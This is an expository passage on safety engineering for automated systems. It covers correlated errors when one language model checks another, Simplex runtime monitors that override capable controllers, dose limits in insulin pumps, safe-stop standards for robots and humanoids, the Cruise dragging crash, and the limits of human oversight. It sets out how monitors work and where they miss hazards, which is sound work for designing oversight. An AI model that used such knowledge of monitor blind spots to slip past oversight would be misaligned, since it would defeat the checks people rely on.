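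A majority vote among diverse detectors can also perform worse than the best detector alone. The vote of those five detectors had a mean average precision of 0.56, while the best of them achieved 0.59.

Using one language model to check another, for instance on prescriptions, has the same weakness. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of questions and 60% on another, which is roughly double the rate expected by chance, or more. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) examined classifiers that judge claims from the internal states of language models. A second classifier exposed only a third to two fifths of the better classifier's mistakes.

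### Different sensors and different methods

Redundancy works better if the channels have different physical weaknesses. Cameras need light and contrast. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, works in the dark but works poorly around glass and in thick fog. Radar works well in fog but gives a coarse picture. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) adds that it matters whether the channels fail in the same way. If they give different wrong answers, the disagreement can at least trigger a stop.

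The benefit of having three kinds of sensor depends on how the car processes their data. If one network combines all the data, the car still has only one detector. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software detected the woman but kept reclassifying her, so another sensor feeding the same software would probably not have helped.

Developers can therefore vary the method too. A neural network recognises pedestrians by their appearance, while a simple geometric program can check whether laser points form an object standing on the road. The program can't distinguish a child from a litter bin, but it can still detect a child in a dinosaur costume if the network's training images included no such costume.

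According to Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the Boeing 777 has two different flight controllers. The normal one is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. The secondary one is simpler and uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had by then been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft in conditions that the secondary one can handle.

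### The Simplex arrangement

Lui Sha pioneered a general version of this design, called the *Simplex architecture*. It has a capable controller that nobody can fully verify, a trusted controller that is simple enough to verify, and a switch between them. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule, which the system repeats many times a second:

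1. The capable controller proposes a command, such as "keep going at this speed".
2. The monitor predicts the state the system will be in after one short time step if it obeys.
3. If that state is safe, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If not, the trusted controller's command replaces it.

*Runtime assurance* is the wider name for designs of this kind. The capable controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a tight turn over Arizona in 2016. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

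### Choosing when to switch

A state counts as safe only if the trusted controller can still prevent an accident from there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car traveling at 100 mph two feet from a wall, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time.

Suppose a driverless shuttle is travelling at 10 metres per second (about 22 mph), and its trusted controller can only brake in a straight line. The shuttle covers 3 metres in the 0.3 seconds before the brakes respond, then another 10 metres as they slow it at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 13 metres to stop.

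If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and finds an obstacle 13.5 metres ahead, it has to brake immediately, because by the next check the shuttle would be 12.5 metres away and unable to stop in time. If a wet road halved its braking, the shuttle would need 23 metres to stop. The engineers must either set the boundary for the worst road within the operating limits, and accept early braking on dry days, or find a reliable way to measure grip.

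A formula like this one is an *explicit* boundary. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) also describes *implicit* boundaries, where the monitor simulates the trusted controller's manoeuvre from the predicted state and checks that it stays safe. Implicit boundaries are useful when nobody can write down a formula, but the simulation has to finish before the next command is due.

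For more complicated machines, Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, use mathematical proofs to find a region from which the trusted backup controller can always recover. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, object that existing methods of designing this controller set no deadline for correcting the system's course.

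Some runtime monitors change the agent's proposed command only as much as safety requires, rather than taking full control. A shuttle, for example, might slow down slightly instead of making an emergency stop.

### Why engineers can verify the monitor

Checking an answer is often much easier than producing it. Sha illustrates this with a fast sorting program that nobody can verify. A small, verified program lets the fast one rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the fast program gets it wrong or takes too long, a slower, verified program sorts the items instead, so the final list is correct whatever mistakes the fast program contains.

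The shuttle's monitor likewise uses only a distance, a speed and a short calculation that a reviewer can read. It doesn't depend on how the network produced its command to keep going. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying such a monitor gets no harder as the capable controller becomes more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat the verification when they change that controller. A team can therefore retrain the network every month and keep the same monitor.

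The engineers still have to show that faults in the network can't corrupt the monitor or the trusted controller, that both run on time, and that both work correctly despite the faults they are meant to handle. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with a monitor. If a shuttle's main controller proposes a collision course every few minutes, the monitor may keep the shuttle safe, but the shuttle will spend much of the journey stopped.

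### Letting the monitor use the network's output

Perception Simplex, an earlier design for cars, has this problem in a milder form. A geometric lidar program checks for obstacles that the driving network has missed and brings the car to a full stop if it finds one. Since the program has no lane data, it also brakes for some objects beside the car's path.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) lets information pass in both directions between the safety program and the system it checks. The safety program can send the route planner an obstacle's location, so that the planner may be able to steer around it before the car brakes. It can also use the network's estimate of the lanes to brake for an obstacle in the car's own lane but only release the throttle for one in the next lane. Safety standards normally prohibit using a network's output this way, because its errors could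 then affect the program that is supposed to catch them.

Bansal and colleagues allow a monitor to use another function's output if that function is independent of the one being monitored, meaning that neither feeds into the other. A monitor for obstacle detection can therefore use the output of lane detection. It can't use the output of a program that cleans up the sensor data before obstacle detection, because a fault in that program could hide an obstacle from both the detection network and the monitor.

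The guarantee covers missed obstacles only while the lane estimate is correct and the sensors work. The obstacles must also be stationary or moving away from the car, and the car must be slow enough to stop for anything the lidar program is certain to detect.

They tested the use of lane estimates in a simulator, with ten runs for each arrangement, and made the network miss every obstacle:

| | Network alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
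|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in the next lane: runs with a collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed | 10 | 1 | 7 |

When the obstacle was in the car's lane, both Simplex designs stopped the car safely, but it never finished the route. In a separate simulator, where the planner could respond to the warnings, the car finished 29 of 39 runs.

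The improvement from one completed route to seven is large for such a small test. Lane and obstacle detection are independent in that neither feeds into the other, but both use the same cameras and lidar. This is a weakness because low sun could disrupt both at once. The safety program might then place an obstacle in the wrong lane and fail to brake for it.

Bansal and colleagues reply that a car with wrong lane estimates is already in danger. That is true if it drifts into oncoming traffic, but a car can often misplace a lane line for a second without harm. Suppose a lane error alone leads to unsafe driving 20% of the time, and an uncaught missed obstacle does so 90% of the time. Suppose also that a lane error misleads the safety program 90% of the time. When a lane error and a missed obstacle occur together, the paper's formulas give a 20% chance of unsafe driving with Perception Simplex,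 85% with Synergistic Simplex and 92% with no monitor. The added risk is marginal, as Bansal and colleagues claim, only if the two errors rarely coincide.

### What monitors miss

A monitor that gets its list of obstacles from the network it is checking will miss every pedestrian the network misses. A separate sensor helps, but it has limits too. The lidar program in Perception Simplex can guarantee detection only of obstacles above a minimum height, which increases with distance. If that height is 10 centimetres plus 1 centimetre for every metre of distance, the program is certain to detect a person lying in the road, about 30 centimetres high, only within 20 metres. On a dry road, the shuttle can brake to a stop in that distance from a top speed of about 28 mph.

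The monitor also relies on assumptions about the machine. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha note in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a system responds, so that the original Simplex design no longer works. If the shuttle's brakes are badly worn, 13 metres may not be enough and the monitor may intervene too late.

False alarms are a problem even when very rare. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If one in a million wrongly triggers the brakes, a vehicle makes an unnecessary emergency stop about every 28 hours. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles driving ten hours a day would make 360 such stops daily, and some will cause rear-end collisions. False alarms can also persuade developers to weaken the protection, as Uber did when it added the one-second braking delay.

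Simple rules miss many hazards. A rule against hitting anything is fairly easy to monitor, but it wouldn't catch a taxi that passes a stopped school bus without coming near an obstacle. Recognising the bus and its signals requires much the same learned perception that the monitor was supposed to check. A dose limit on the prescription agent would likewise miss the patient who feels dizzy on the stairs after taking a dose within the limit.

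### Dose limits in insulin delivery

Medical pumps already use simple limits to make unpredictable controllers safer. Sha's example is a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers after surgery. Here the patient is the controller whose behavior can't be verified. Such a pump might deliver 1 milligram of morphine per press and then not respond to the button for six minutes, which limits the patient to about 10 milligrams an hour however often they press.

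Automated insulin delivery for type 1 diabetes is harder. A sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes, and an algorithm sets the dose. One useful safeguard is a limit on *active insulin*, the insulin the pump has delivered that hasn't finished working.

Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 2.5 millimoles per litre. The true level is 7, and levels below about 4 are too low. The sensor wrongly reads 16, so the algorithm, aiming for 6, orders 4 units. That is enough to lower glucose by 10, which could kill the patient. With a limit of 1 unit of active insulin, glucose would fall only to 4.5. The limit doesn't use the glucose reading, so it works even when the sensor is wrong.

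But when the reading of 16 is correct, the patient needs 4 units and at first gets only 1. Glucose stays high for longer, which is usually less urgent than a severe low but does harm over time. The limit must also suit the patient, since a dose that barely affects a large adult could be dangerous for a small child.

A second rule can stop the pump if glucose is heading too low. It has to do so early because insulin already in the body keeps working for hours, much as the shuttle keeps moving after the brakes go on. This rule does depend on the sensor, so a reading that is too high can prevent it from stopping the pump. The pump also can't safely stay off for long, because a person with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours without insulin. Neither rule helps if the algorithm gives too little insulin, and neither can account for a run the patient is about to take.

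## Stopping safely when something fails

A press can safely switch itself off after a fault and stay off until somebody repairs it, but an insulin pump that switches itself off endangers the patient within hours. Designers therefore have to decide, for each serious fault, whether the machine should stop, keep running with reduced function, or keep running in full until it reaches a safe point.

A *fail-safe* system goes to a safe state, usually a standstill, as soon as it detects a fault. A system with *degraded operation* continues at lower speed or with fewer functions. A *fail-operational* system keeps its full function after a failure, so it needs backup components that are already running.

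| | Problem with stopping at once | Usual response | What must keep working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced factory arm | Almost none | Stop and cut the power | Brakes that hold the arm up |
| Truck on a motorway | Traffic behind may hit it | Slow down and drive to a refuge | Steering, brakes and some sensing |
| Airliner | It can't stop in the air | Fly to a suitable airport | Flight controls, perhaps for hours |
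| Surgical robot in tissue | The patient still breathes and may bleed | Hold still until the surgeon takes over | The grip and a manual release |

Suppose an automated truck loses one of its two braking computers and stops in its lane. A car is following at 31 metres per second (70 mph). Its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, so the car needs about 115 metres to stop. If the driver notices the truck from 100 metres away, the car will hit it at about 33 mph.

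The truck could instead drive 1 kilometre to a lay-by at 15 metres per second, which takes 67 seconds. If the remaining computer fails once in 10,000 hours, the chance that it fails on the way is about 2 in a million. For an airliner three hours from an airport and relying on the same computer, the chance would be 3 in 10,000, which is one reason airliners carry more spares. Both figures assume that whatever broke the first computer has not also damaged the second.

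When a surgical robot fails, the right response can depend on what the instrument is doing. A clamp closing a bleeding artery should stay closed, but if the same clamp is holding a loop of bowel that moves with each breath, locking the arm could tear the tissue. The robot may not be able to detect which case applies, so the surgeon needs a mechanical release and a team ready to finish the operation by hand.

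### Stops under ISO 10218:2025

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, was last revised in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 the complete installation, including the gripper and the layout. According to the introduction to BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of Part 1, the standard no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" because engineers can validate only a whole application as collaborative. For example, fitting a knife to an otherwise safe arm makes it dangerous.

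The standard covers three kinds of stop. A *protective stop* begins when a safety device, such as a scanner, detects a person. An *emergency stop* requires somebody to press a button. A *normal stop* is used at times such as the end of a shift. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* adds that the normal stop should discourage workers from routinely using the emergency button.

By default, the protective stop must reach performance level d, which means fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. The emergency stop needs only level c, which allows up to three. Its requirement is lower because it is a backup that works only if somebody notices the danger and reaches the button.

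A separate electrical standard, EN 60204-1, defines three categories of stop by what happens to the power. In a *category 0* stop, the machine loses power immediately. In *category 1*, it brakes under control and then loses power, and in *category 2*, it brakes and keeps its power. Cutting power can let a raised arm fall. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, report that the new edition therefore requires the arm to hold a safe position if the power fails.

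### Limits on force and pressure

Some robots are allowed to touch people while moving if the contact is gentle enough. ISO 10218-2 sets limits on force, which matter most for broad contact such as a padded arm, and on pressure, which matter most for corners and edges. It also distinguishes between a knock that pushes a person's arm away and a contact that clamps the arm against something. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the team installing the robot now has to measure these forces and pressures.

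Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, worked out a safe speed for one arm from ISO/TS 15066, the earlier specification whose content is now largely in ISO 10218-2. They treated a person's chest as a spring and used this formula:

*v* = *pA* / √(*μk*)

The pressure limit *p* for a brief contact with the chest is 240 newtons per square centimetre, and the contact area *A* is 1 square centimetre. The chest's stiffness *k* is 25,000 newtons per metre. The effective mass *μ* is 9.2 kg, which combines about 12 kg for the moving robot with 40 kg for the person. The speed limit is therefore 0.50 metres per second, and Svarny and colleagues ran the arm at 0.42. If a sharp part reduced the contact area to a quarter of a square centimetre, the limit would fall to about 0.13 metres per second.

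The specification allows no such contact with the head, so their robot slowed down for a nearby hand but stopped for a nearby head. This depends on a camera system that can tell heads from hands, and theirs was not safety-rated.

### How far away the robot must start to stop

The alternative is to stop the robot before anyone can touch it. The distance between them must allow for how far both the person and the robot move from the moment the person is detected until the robot is at rest. Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards them at 1.0 metres per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop.

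| Contribution | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Robot's movement before it brakes | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Robot's stopping distance | Measured | 0.15 |
| Reach into the sensed area before detection | Allowance | 0.20 |
| Uncertainty in both positions | Allowance | 0.10 |
| **Total** | | **1.19** |

The ISO/TS 15066 formula uses these terms, but lists the uncertainties for the person and the robot separately. The robot must begin to stop when the person is 1.19 metres away. This distance includes how far the person walks while the robot brakes, without which it would be only 0.71 metres.

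Slow perception makes the required distance much longer. The person and the robot approach each other at 2.6 metres per second during the reaction time, so each extra tenth of a second adds 0.26 metres. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, point out that the worst delay occurs when something changes just after the camera takes a picture, because the system must then repeat most of its processing. A network that needs 0.2 seconds per image can therefore take 0.4 seconds to respond. If that raises the total reaction time from 0.1 to 0.5 seconds, the required distance grows to 2.23 metres, and a circle of that radius covers three and a half times as much floor.

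The inputs also change in service. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) lists heat, payload, floor surface, wear and dirty sensors among the causes. In its example, a robot needs 1.90 metres of clearance under its original conditions, so a person 2.0 metres away appears safe. Under one particular day's conditions, the same person is 0.86 metres too close.

Keeping a robot far from people slows its work because it keeps stopping. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, simulated an arm working near a moving person for 15,000 seconds. With the conventional speed rule, the arm completed 41 laps of its task. With a controller that predicted the closest approach and could steer aside, it completed 994 but strayed badly from the planned path. They also built a version that stays closer to the path and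 brakes as hard as possible if it can't find a safe command, which is a sensible fallback for an arm bolted to the ceiling.

### Why a humanoid can't just switch off

A walking humanoid needs its motors to stay upright, so an emergency stop that cuts their power can make it fall, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. A 60 kg humanoid walking at 1 metre per second has 30 joules of kinetic energy. If its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 470 joules, nearly 16 times as much.

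In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens (2026) tried to find exactly where conventional certification stops working. They put a Unitree G1 humanoid in a 3 by 1.5 metre cell with a light curtain across the open side. They could assess the curtain and the safety controller by the usual methods. The last step in stopping the humanoid relies on its balancing software, and nobody has established a failure rate for that software. In a comparable Siemens design for ordinary machines, the last step is a pair of switches that cut the power, with about 1.5 dangerous failures per billion hours.

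The humanoid also has to put its raised foot down before it can stop if the command arrives mid-stride, and stopping too abruptly can make it fall. Ding and colleagues measured stopping times of 0.3 to 1.0 seconds and put the worst total response time at about 1.1 seconds. A person can walk 1.76 metres in that time, which is more than the length of the cell's shorter side, and the robot may be walking towards them.

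In 12 trials, Ding and colleagues interrupted communication with the robot, and each time it came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but 12 trials are too few to show that falls are rare, since a robot that fell in one stop out of ten would still have a 28% chance of staying upright in all 12. The robot also stays balanced only while its battery, sensors and software keep working.

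Ding and colleagues tentatively compare this stop to category 1. It seems closer to category 2, because the robot needs power to remain standing. If the robot could sit down and then cut the power, it would have a safe state that doesn't depend on software, though it would need time and space to sit.

No published ISO standard covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to balance. BSI's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, the proposal for a new standard, explains that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots and that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is still a committee draft under consultation, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It covers these robots, including four-legged and wheeled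 ones, in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. A second part will cover installation.

*How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, from Novanta, which is helping to draft the standards, gives a three-year timetable starting in July 2025, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028. Until then, a factory has to show for itself that its robots are safe. The simplest precaution is probably to keep people beyond the distance a robot could cover by walking and then falling.

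### Fallback states for vehicles

SAE International defines a vehicle's *minimal risk condition* as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At Level 3, a person may have to bring the car to that condition, but at Level 4 the system must be able to do so by itself. The term "minimal" is slightly misleading because the risk depends on where the car stops and what it can still do.

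A self-driving vehicle needs working brakes and a rough idea of the road ahead to stop in its lane. To pull over, it also needs steering and a view of the kerb and the next lane, but the fault may be in the camera that provides that view. One solution is for the main computer to send a stopping path to a backup computer several times a second. If the main computer fails, the backup follows the latest path. That path soon goes out of date, for example because a cyclist can ride into it, so the backup needs some sensing of its own.

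A stop that is acceptable on a quiet street may be dangerous on a level crossing or outside a fire station. Many cars stopping for the same reason can also block traffic in a district, as Waymo's taxis did in parts of San Francisco during the December 2025 power outage.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing Fifth Street against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her at about 19 mph and ran over her. It stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet and reaching 7.7 mph before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

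Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and released the firm's report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The software had misjudged where the woman was and classified the crash as a side impact, so it tried to move out of traffic instead of staying still. Her legs were in view of a camera on the car's left side throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them correctly. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would have investigated before driving on.

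Pulling over was a reasonable default in other circumstances. San Francisco's fire department had complained for months that stalled robotaxis were obstructing its crews, and a car that has lost a wing mirror should not block a lane. But the software decided whether to move using a classification that was most likely to be wrong after an unusual crash.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide. In November it recalled the software in 950 cars. The new version would keep the car stationary after a crash like this one. In its recall report to NHTSA, Cruise estimated that without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A large fleet could drive 10 million miles in a few weeks.

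Cruise also omitted the dragging from an early report to NHTSA. It later admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Justifying the fallback

Developers should analyse a fallback as they would any other action that can hurt people. In an STPA table, "pull over" needs its own row, and the column for when giving the command is unsafe should include cases such as a person under the car or a cyclist passing on the right.

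The next step is to compare the fallback with the alternatives at that moment. Suppose a car has hit something it can't identify. Assume that pulling over with somebody trapped underneath has a 50% chance of causing further serious injury, and that staying in its lane on a city street has a 0.1% chance of another vehicle running into it and seriously injuring someone. Ignoring the other risks of moving, the car should pull over only if the chance that somebody is trapped is below 0.2%. On a dark motorway, where staying put might carry a 5% risk, the threshold would be 10%.

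These inputs are guesses, but they show what evidence the safety case needs. The developer has to show that the car can detect when the chance is below the threshold, using sensors that may have just been in a crash. A label such as "side impact" is not enough. If the car can't detect this, it needs a default action for that place, which on a city street should be to stay still and call for help.

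The safety case also has to cover a second failure during the fallback. The runtime monitor that triggers a stop may not be designed to handle a tyre that bursts halfway to the kerb. Ordinary driving provides little evidence about such cases, because a fleet can drive millions of miles and pull over after a crash only a handful of times. Most of the evidence has to come from simulations and staged tests, which should include dummies under the car as well as in front of it.

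## Designing human oversight that works

A driverless car that stops and calls for help needs a person to answer. That person can get tired, trust the machine too much or have too many calls to handle. Developers often describe them as a safeguard, so the safety case needs evidence of what they can do in the time available, just as it needs evidence of how well the brakes work.

### Four different jobs

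Human oversight can mean at least four jobs, and each needs different things:

| Role | Time | Information | Skill and authority | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action, like a doctor signing renewals | Enough to form an independent view | The patient's record, as well as the agent's summary | Can make the decision alone, and can refuse without penalty | Nearly everything gets approved within seconds |
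| Supervising and intervening, like a safety driver | More than a slow responder needs | The surroundings, and what the agent is about to do | Practised manual control, and an override that works at once | Late or missing interventions |
| Answering the agent's questions remotely | As long as the agent can safely wait | Live pictures with enough context | Knows the local rules, and can answer "I can't tell" | Wrong answers and long queues |
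| Reviewing afterwards | Soon enough to prevent a repeat | Logs and outcomes, including cases that looked routine | Can investigate, and can suspend the agent | The same mistake keeps coming back |

A developer can change the human overseer's role as evidence builds up. In Utah, for example, physicians check an AI system's first prescription renewals before it works with less supervision. But someone who reviews decisions afterwards can protect only later patients, and may take a long time to find a rare mistake. If an agent makes a dangerous renewal once in 1,000 cases and a pharmacist reviews 100 random cases a month, the pharmacist has a 30% chance of seeing none of the dangerous renewals in a year.

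### How quickly drivers take over

A Level 3 car drives itself but may prompt the driver to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments on how long drivers take to do so, measured from the alert or hazard to their first braking, steering or button press. Nearly all the experiments used simulators.

The average was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 70 mph covers 85 metres. Averages for particular groups ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown, so those drivers probably took longer because they could. Comparisons within experiments show what makes a difference:

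| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Having closed eyes beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |
| Getting an audible alert instead of only a visual one | 1.41 seconds faster |

The figures for closed eyes and audible alerts come from five or fewer studies each. The overall average is suspect because practice affects the results and most of the experiments tested the same people repeatedly, whereas a car owner might go months before their first real takeover.

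The average takeover time also doesn't show how slow some drivers are. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses. Suppose the times follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape for such data, with an average of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. About 1 driver in 55 would need more than 7 seconds, a warning time that many studies have used.

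After touching the controls, the driver still has to work out what is happening and respond sensibly. Liang and colleagues calculate, from studies that recommended a warning time, that drivers need about 6 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. At 70 mph, a warning of 8.65 seconds means the car must detect the problem 270 metres ahead. It might manage that for the end of a mapped motorway, but it can't warn the driver about a pedestrian it has failed to detect.

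Warning drivers much earlier isn't a complete solution because, as Liang and colleagues note, drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues favour warnings that adapt to the driver and the situation, but say this approach needs more research, including better predictions of how long a driver will take to respond.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Supervising a Level 2 car is harder in one respect, because the driver may have to notice the problem without any alert. In *Underload on the Road*, McWilliams and Ward (2021) explain that people get worse at detecting rare events over time, with most of the decline in the first 15 minutes. They cite an analysis of one partly automated car that needed its driver to act only every 150 to 250 miles, or about every two and a half to four hours at 60 mph.

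A review of 20 papers on drivers supervising automation excluded studies that gave drivers a second task or let them choose one. Attention is therefore a problem even for people who are trying to do the job properly, unlike the safety driver in the Tempe crash, who was streaming a television show. The evidence is limited because only two of the papers tested people on real roads, and none of the drives lasted more than an hour.

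The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), mostly from work on industrial plants. She pointed out that designers who consider people unreliable automate what they can and leave people the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. Operators then lose skill through lack of practice, but they need more skill than normal when the automation fails, because something unusual is probably happening.

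Operators also need time to understand the current situation. Bainbridge reports that people who ran plants manually might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who takes over quickly from an automatic system has to act on very little information.

Requiring operators to write down readings every few minutes may not keep them alert, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Making the machine fail more often to hold their attention would make them stop trusting it. Bainbridge instead suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or practise in a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least experience on the job.

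A safety case is wrong if it assumes that a human supervisor will notice every failure. Bainbridge calls it "humanly impossible" to watch effectively for unlikely faults for more than about half an hour. That slightly overstates the problem, because in many experiments performance falls and then levels off, and a supervisor who notices half the failures is still useful.

### Radiologists and a suggestion that was wrong

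A person who approves each action doesn't have to wait hours for something to happen, but the main danger in this role is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own judgement or the evidence contradicts it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each image had a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

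| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got fewer than half of those cases right. The study was small, with only five radiologists in that group, and a product that made mistakes this often would probably lose its users' trust.

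A newer trial suggests that the problem is not limited to images or to people who know little about AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. All had taken a course on using AI. For half of them, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others.

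### A trial where dividing the work succeeded

The MASAI trial in Sweden also combined radiologists with AI, and the results were much better. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas on higher-risk images. One radiologist read the mammograms with low or moderate scores, and two read those with the highest scores.

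Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and did 44% fewer readings. False alarms were about equally common, at 1.5% and 1.4%. The AI group later had 1.55 *interval cancers* per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 in the other group. Doctors diagnose these cancers between screening rounds, and they may include some that the screening missed. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's test for showing that AI support was no worse.

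MASAI shows that keeping people involved can work when software determines which cases get more of their attention. In the trial, a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. MASAI tested one AI product in one country's screening programme, so it doesn't prove that the same arrangement will work elsewhere.

### Why the results differ

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone analysed 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The losses were mostly in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains.

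Whether combining people with AI improved accuracy also depended on which was better at the task alone. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In an experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. This is probably because people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong and should be overruled.

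This is a problem for oversight, because developers usually automate a decision once the machine does it well. It also helps explain the results of MASAI. The radiologists were skilled, and the AI mainly did a different job from theirs, whereas in the study by Dratsch and colleagues it proposed an answer to the same question. Very few of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed divided the work in this way, so their average result is weak evidence of how well such a division would perform.

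### When review adds errors

Having a doctor check every prescription renewal decided by an agent can increase the overall error rate. Suppose the agent is wrong in 2% of cases, and the doctor catches 60% of its errors but wrongly overrides 3% of its correct decisions. Missed errors then remain in 0.8% of cases and the doctor adds new errors in about 2.9%, so the total error rate rises from 2% to 3.7%.

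The clinic could instead send the doctor only the tenth of cases that look most doubtful. If those contain 70% of the agent's errors, and the doctor performs as before, the results for 10,000 cases are:

| | No review | Review all | Review the doubtful tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's errors that remain | 200 | 80 | 116 |
| Errors the doctor adds | 0 | 294 | 26 |
| **Total errors** | **200** | **374** | **142** |
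| Cases the doctor reads | 0 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

Reviewing every decision reduces the total number of errors only if the doctor wrongly overrides fewer than 1.2% of correct decisions. But some errors may be worse than others. A needless refusal might mean the patient has to make a phone call, while a dangerous renewal could put them in hospital. Full review is better than none if a missed error does at least 2.45 times as much harm as a needless override, which seems likely for many drugs.

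Selective review depends on the agent or some other check picking the right cases. If the agent is confidently wrong, the doctor will never see the case, so the clinic should also send the doctor a random sample of the rest. It needs to measure both how often the doctor catches the agent's errors and how often the doctor overrules correct decisions. Many organisations count how often reviewers overrule the machine, but without checking who was right, they can't tell whether that number should go up or down.

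### The school bus in Austin

A remote assistant answers questions from an agent that has recognised it may need help. The assistant does not have to watch the agent for hours, but the agent may act on a wrong answer.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one case in Austin, Texas. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo taxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

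Three cars then passed the bus from behind, in the next lane. The taxi sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan. After a fourth car had passed, the assistant replied "No". The taxi drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Nobody was hurt.

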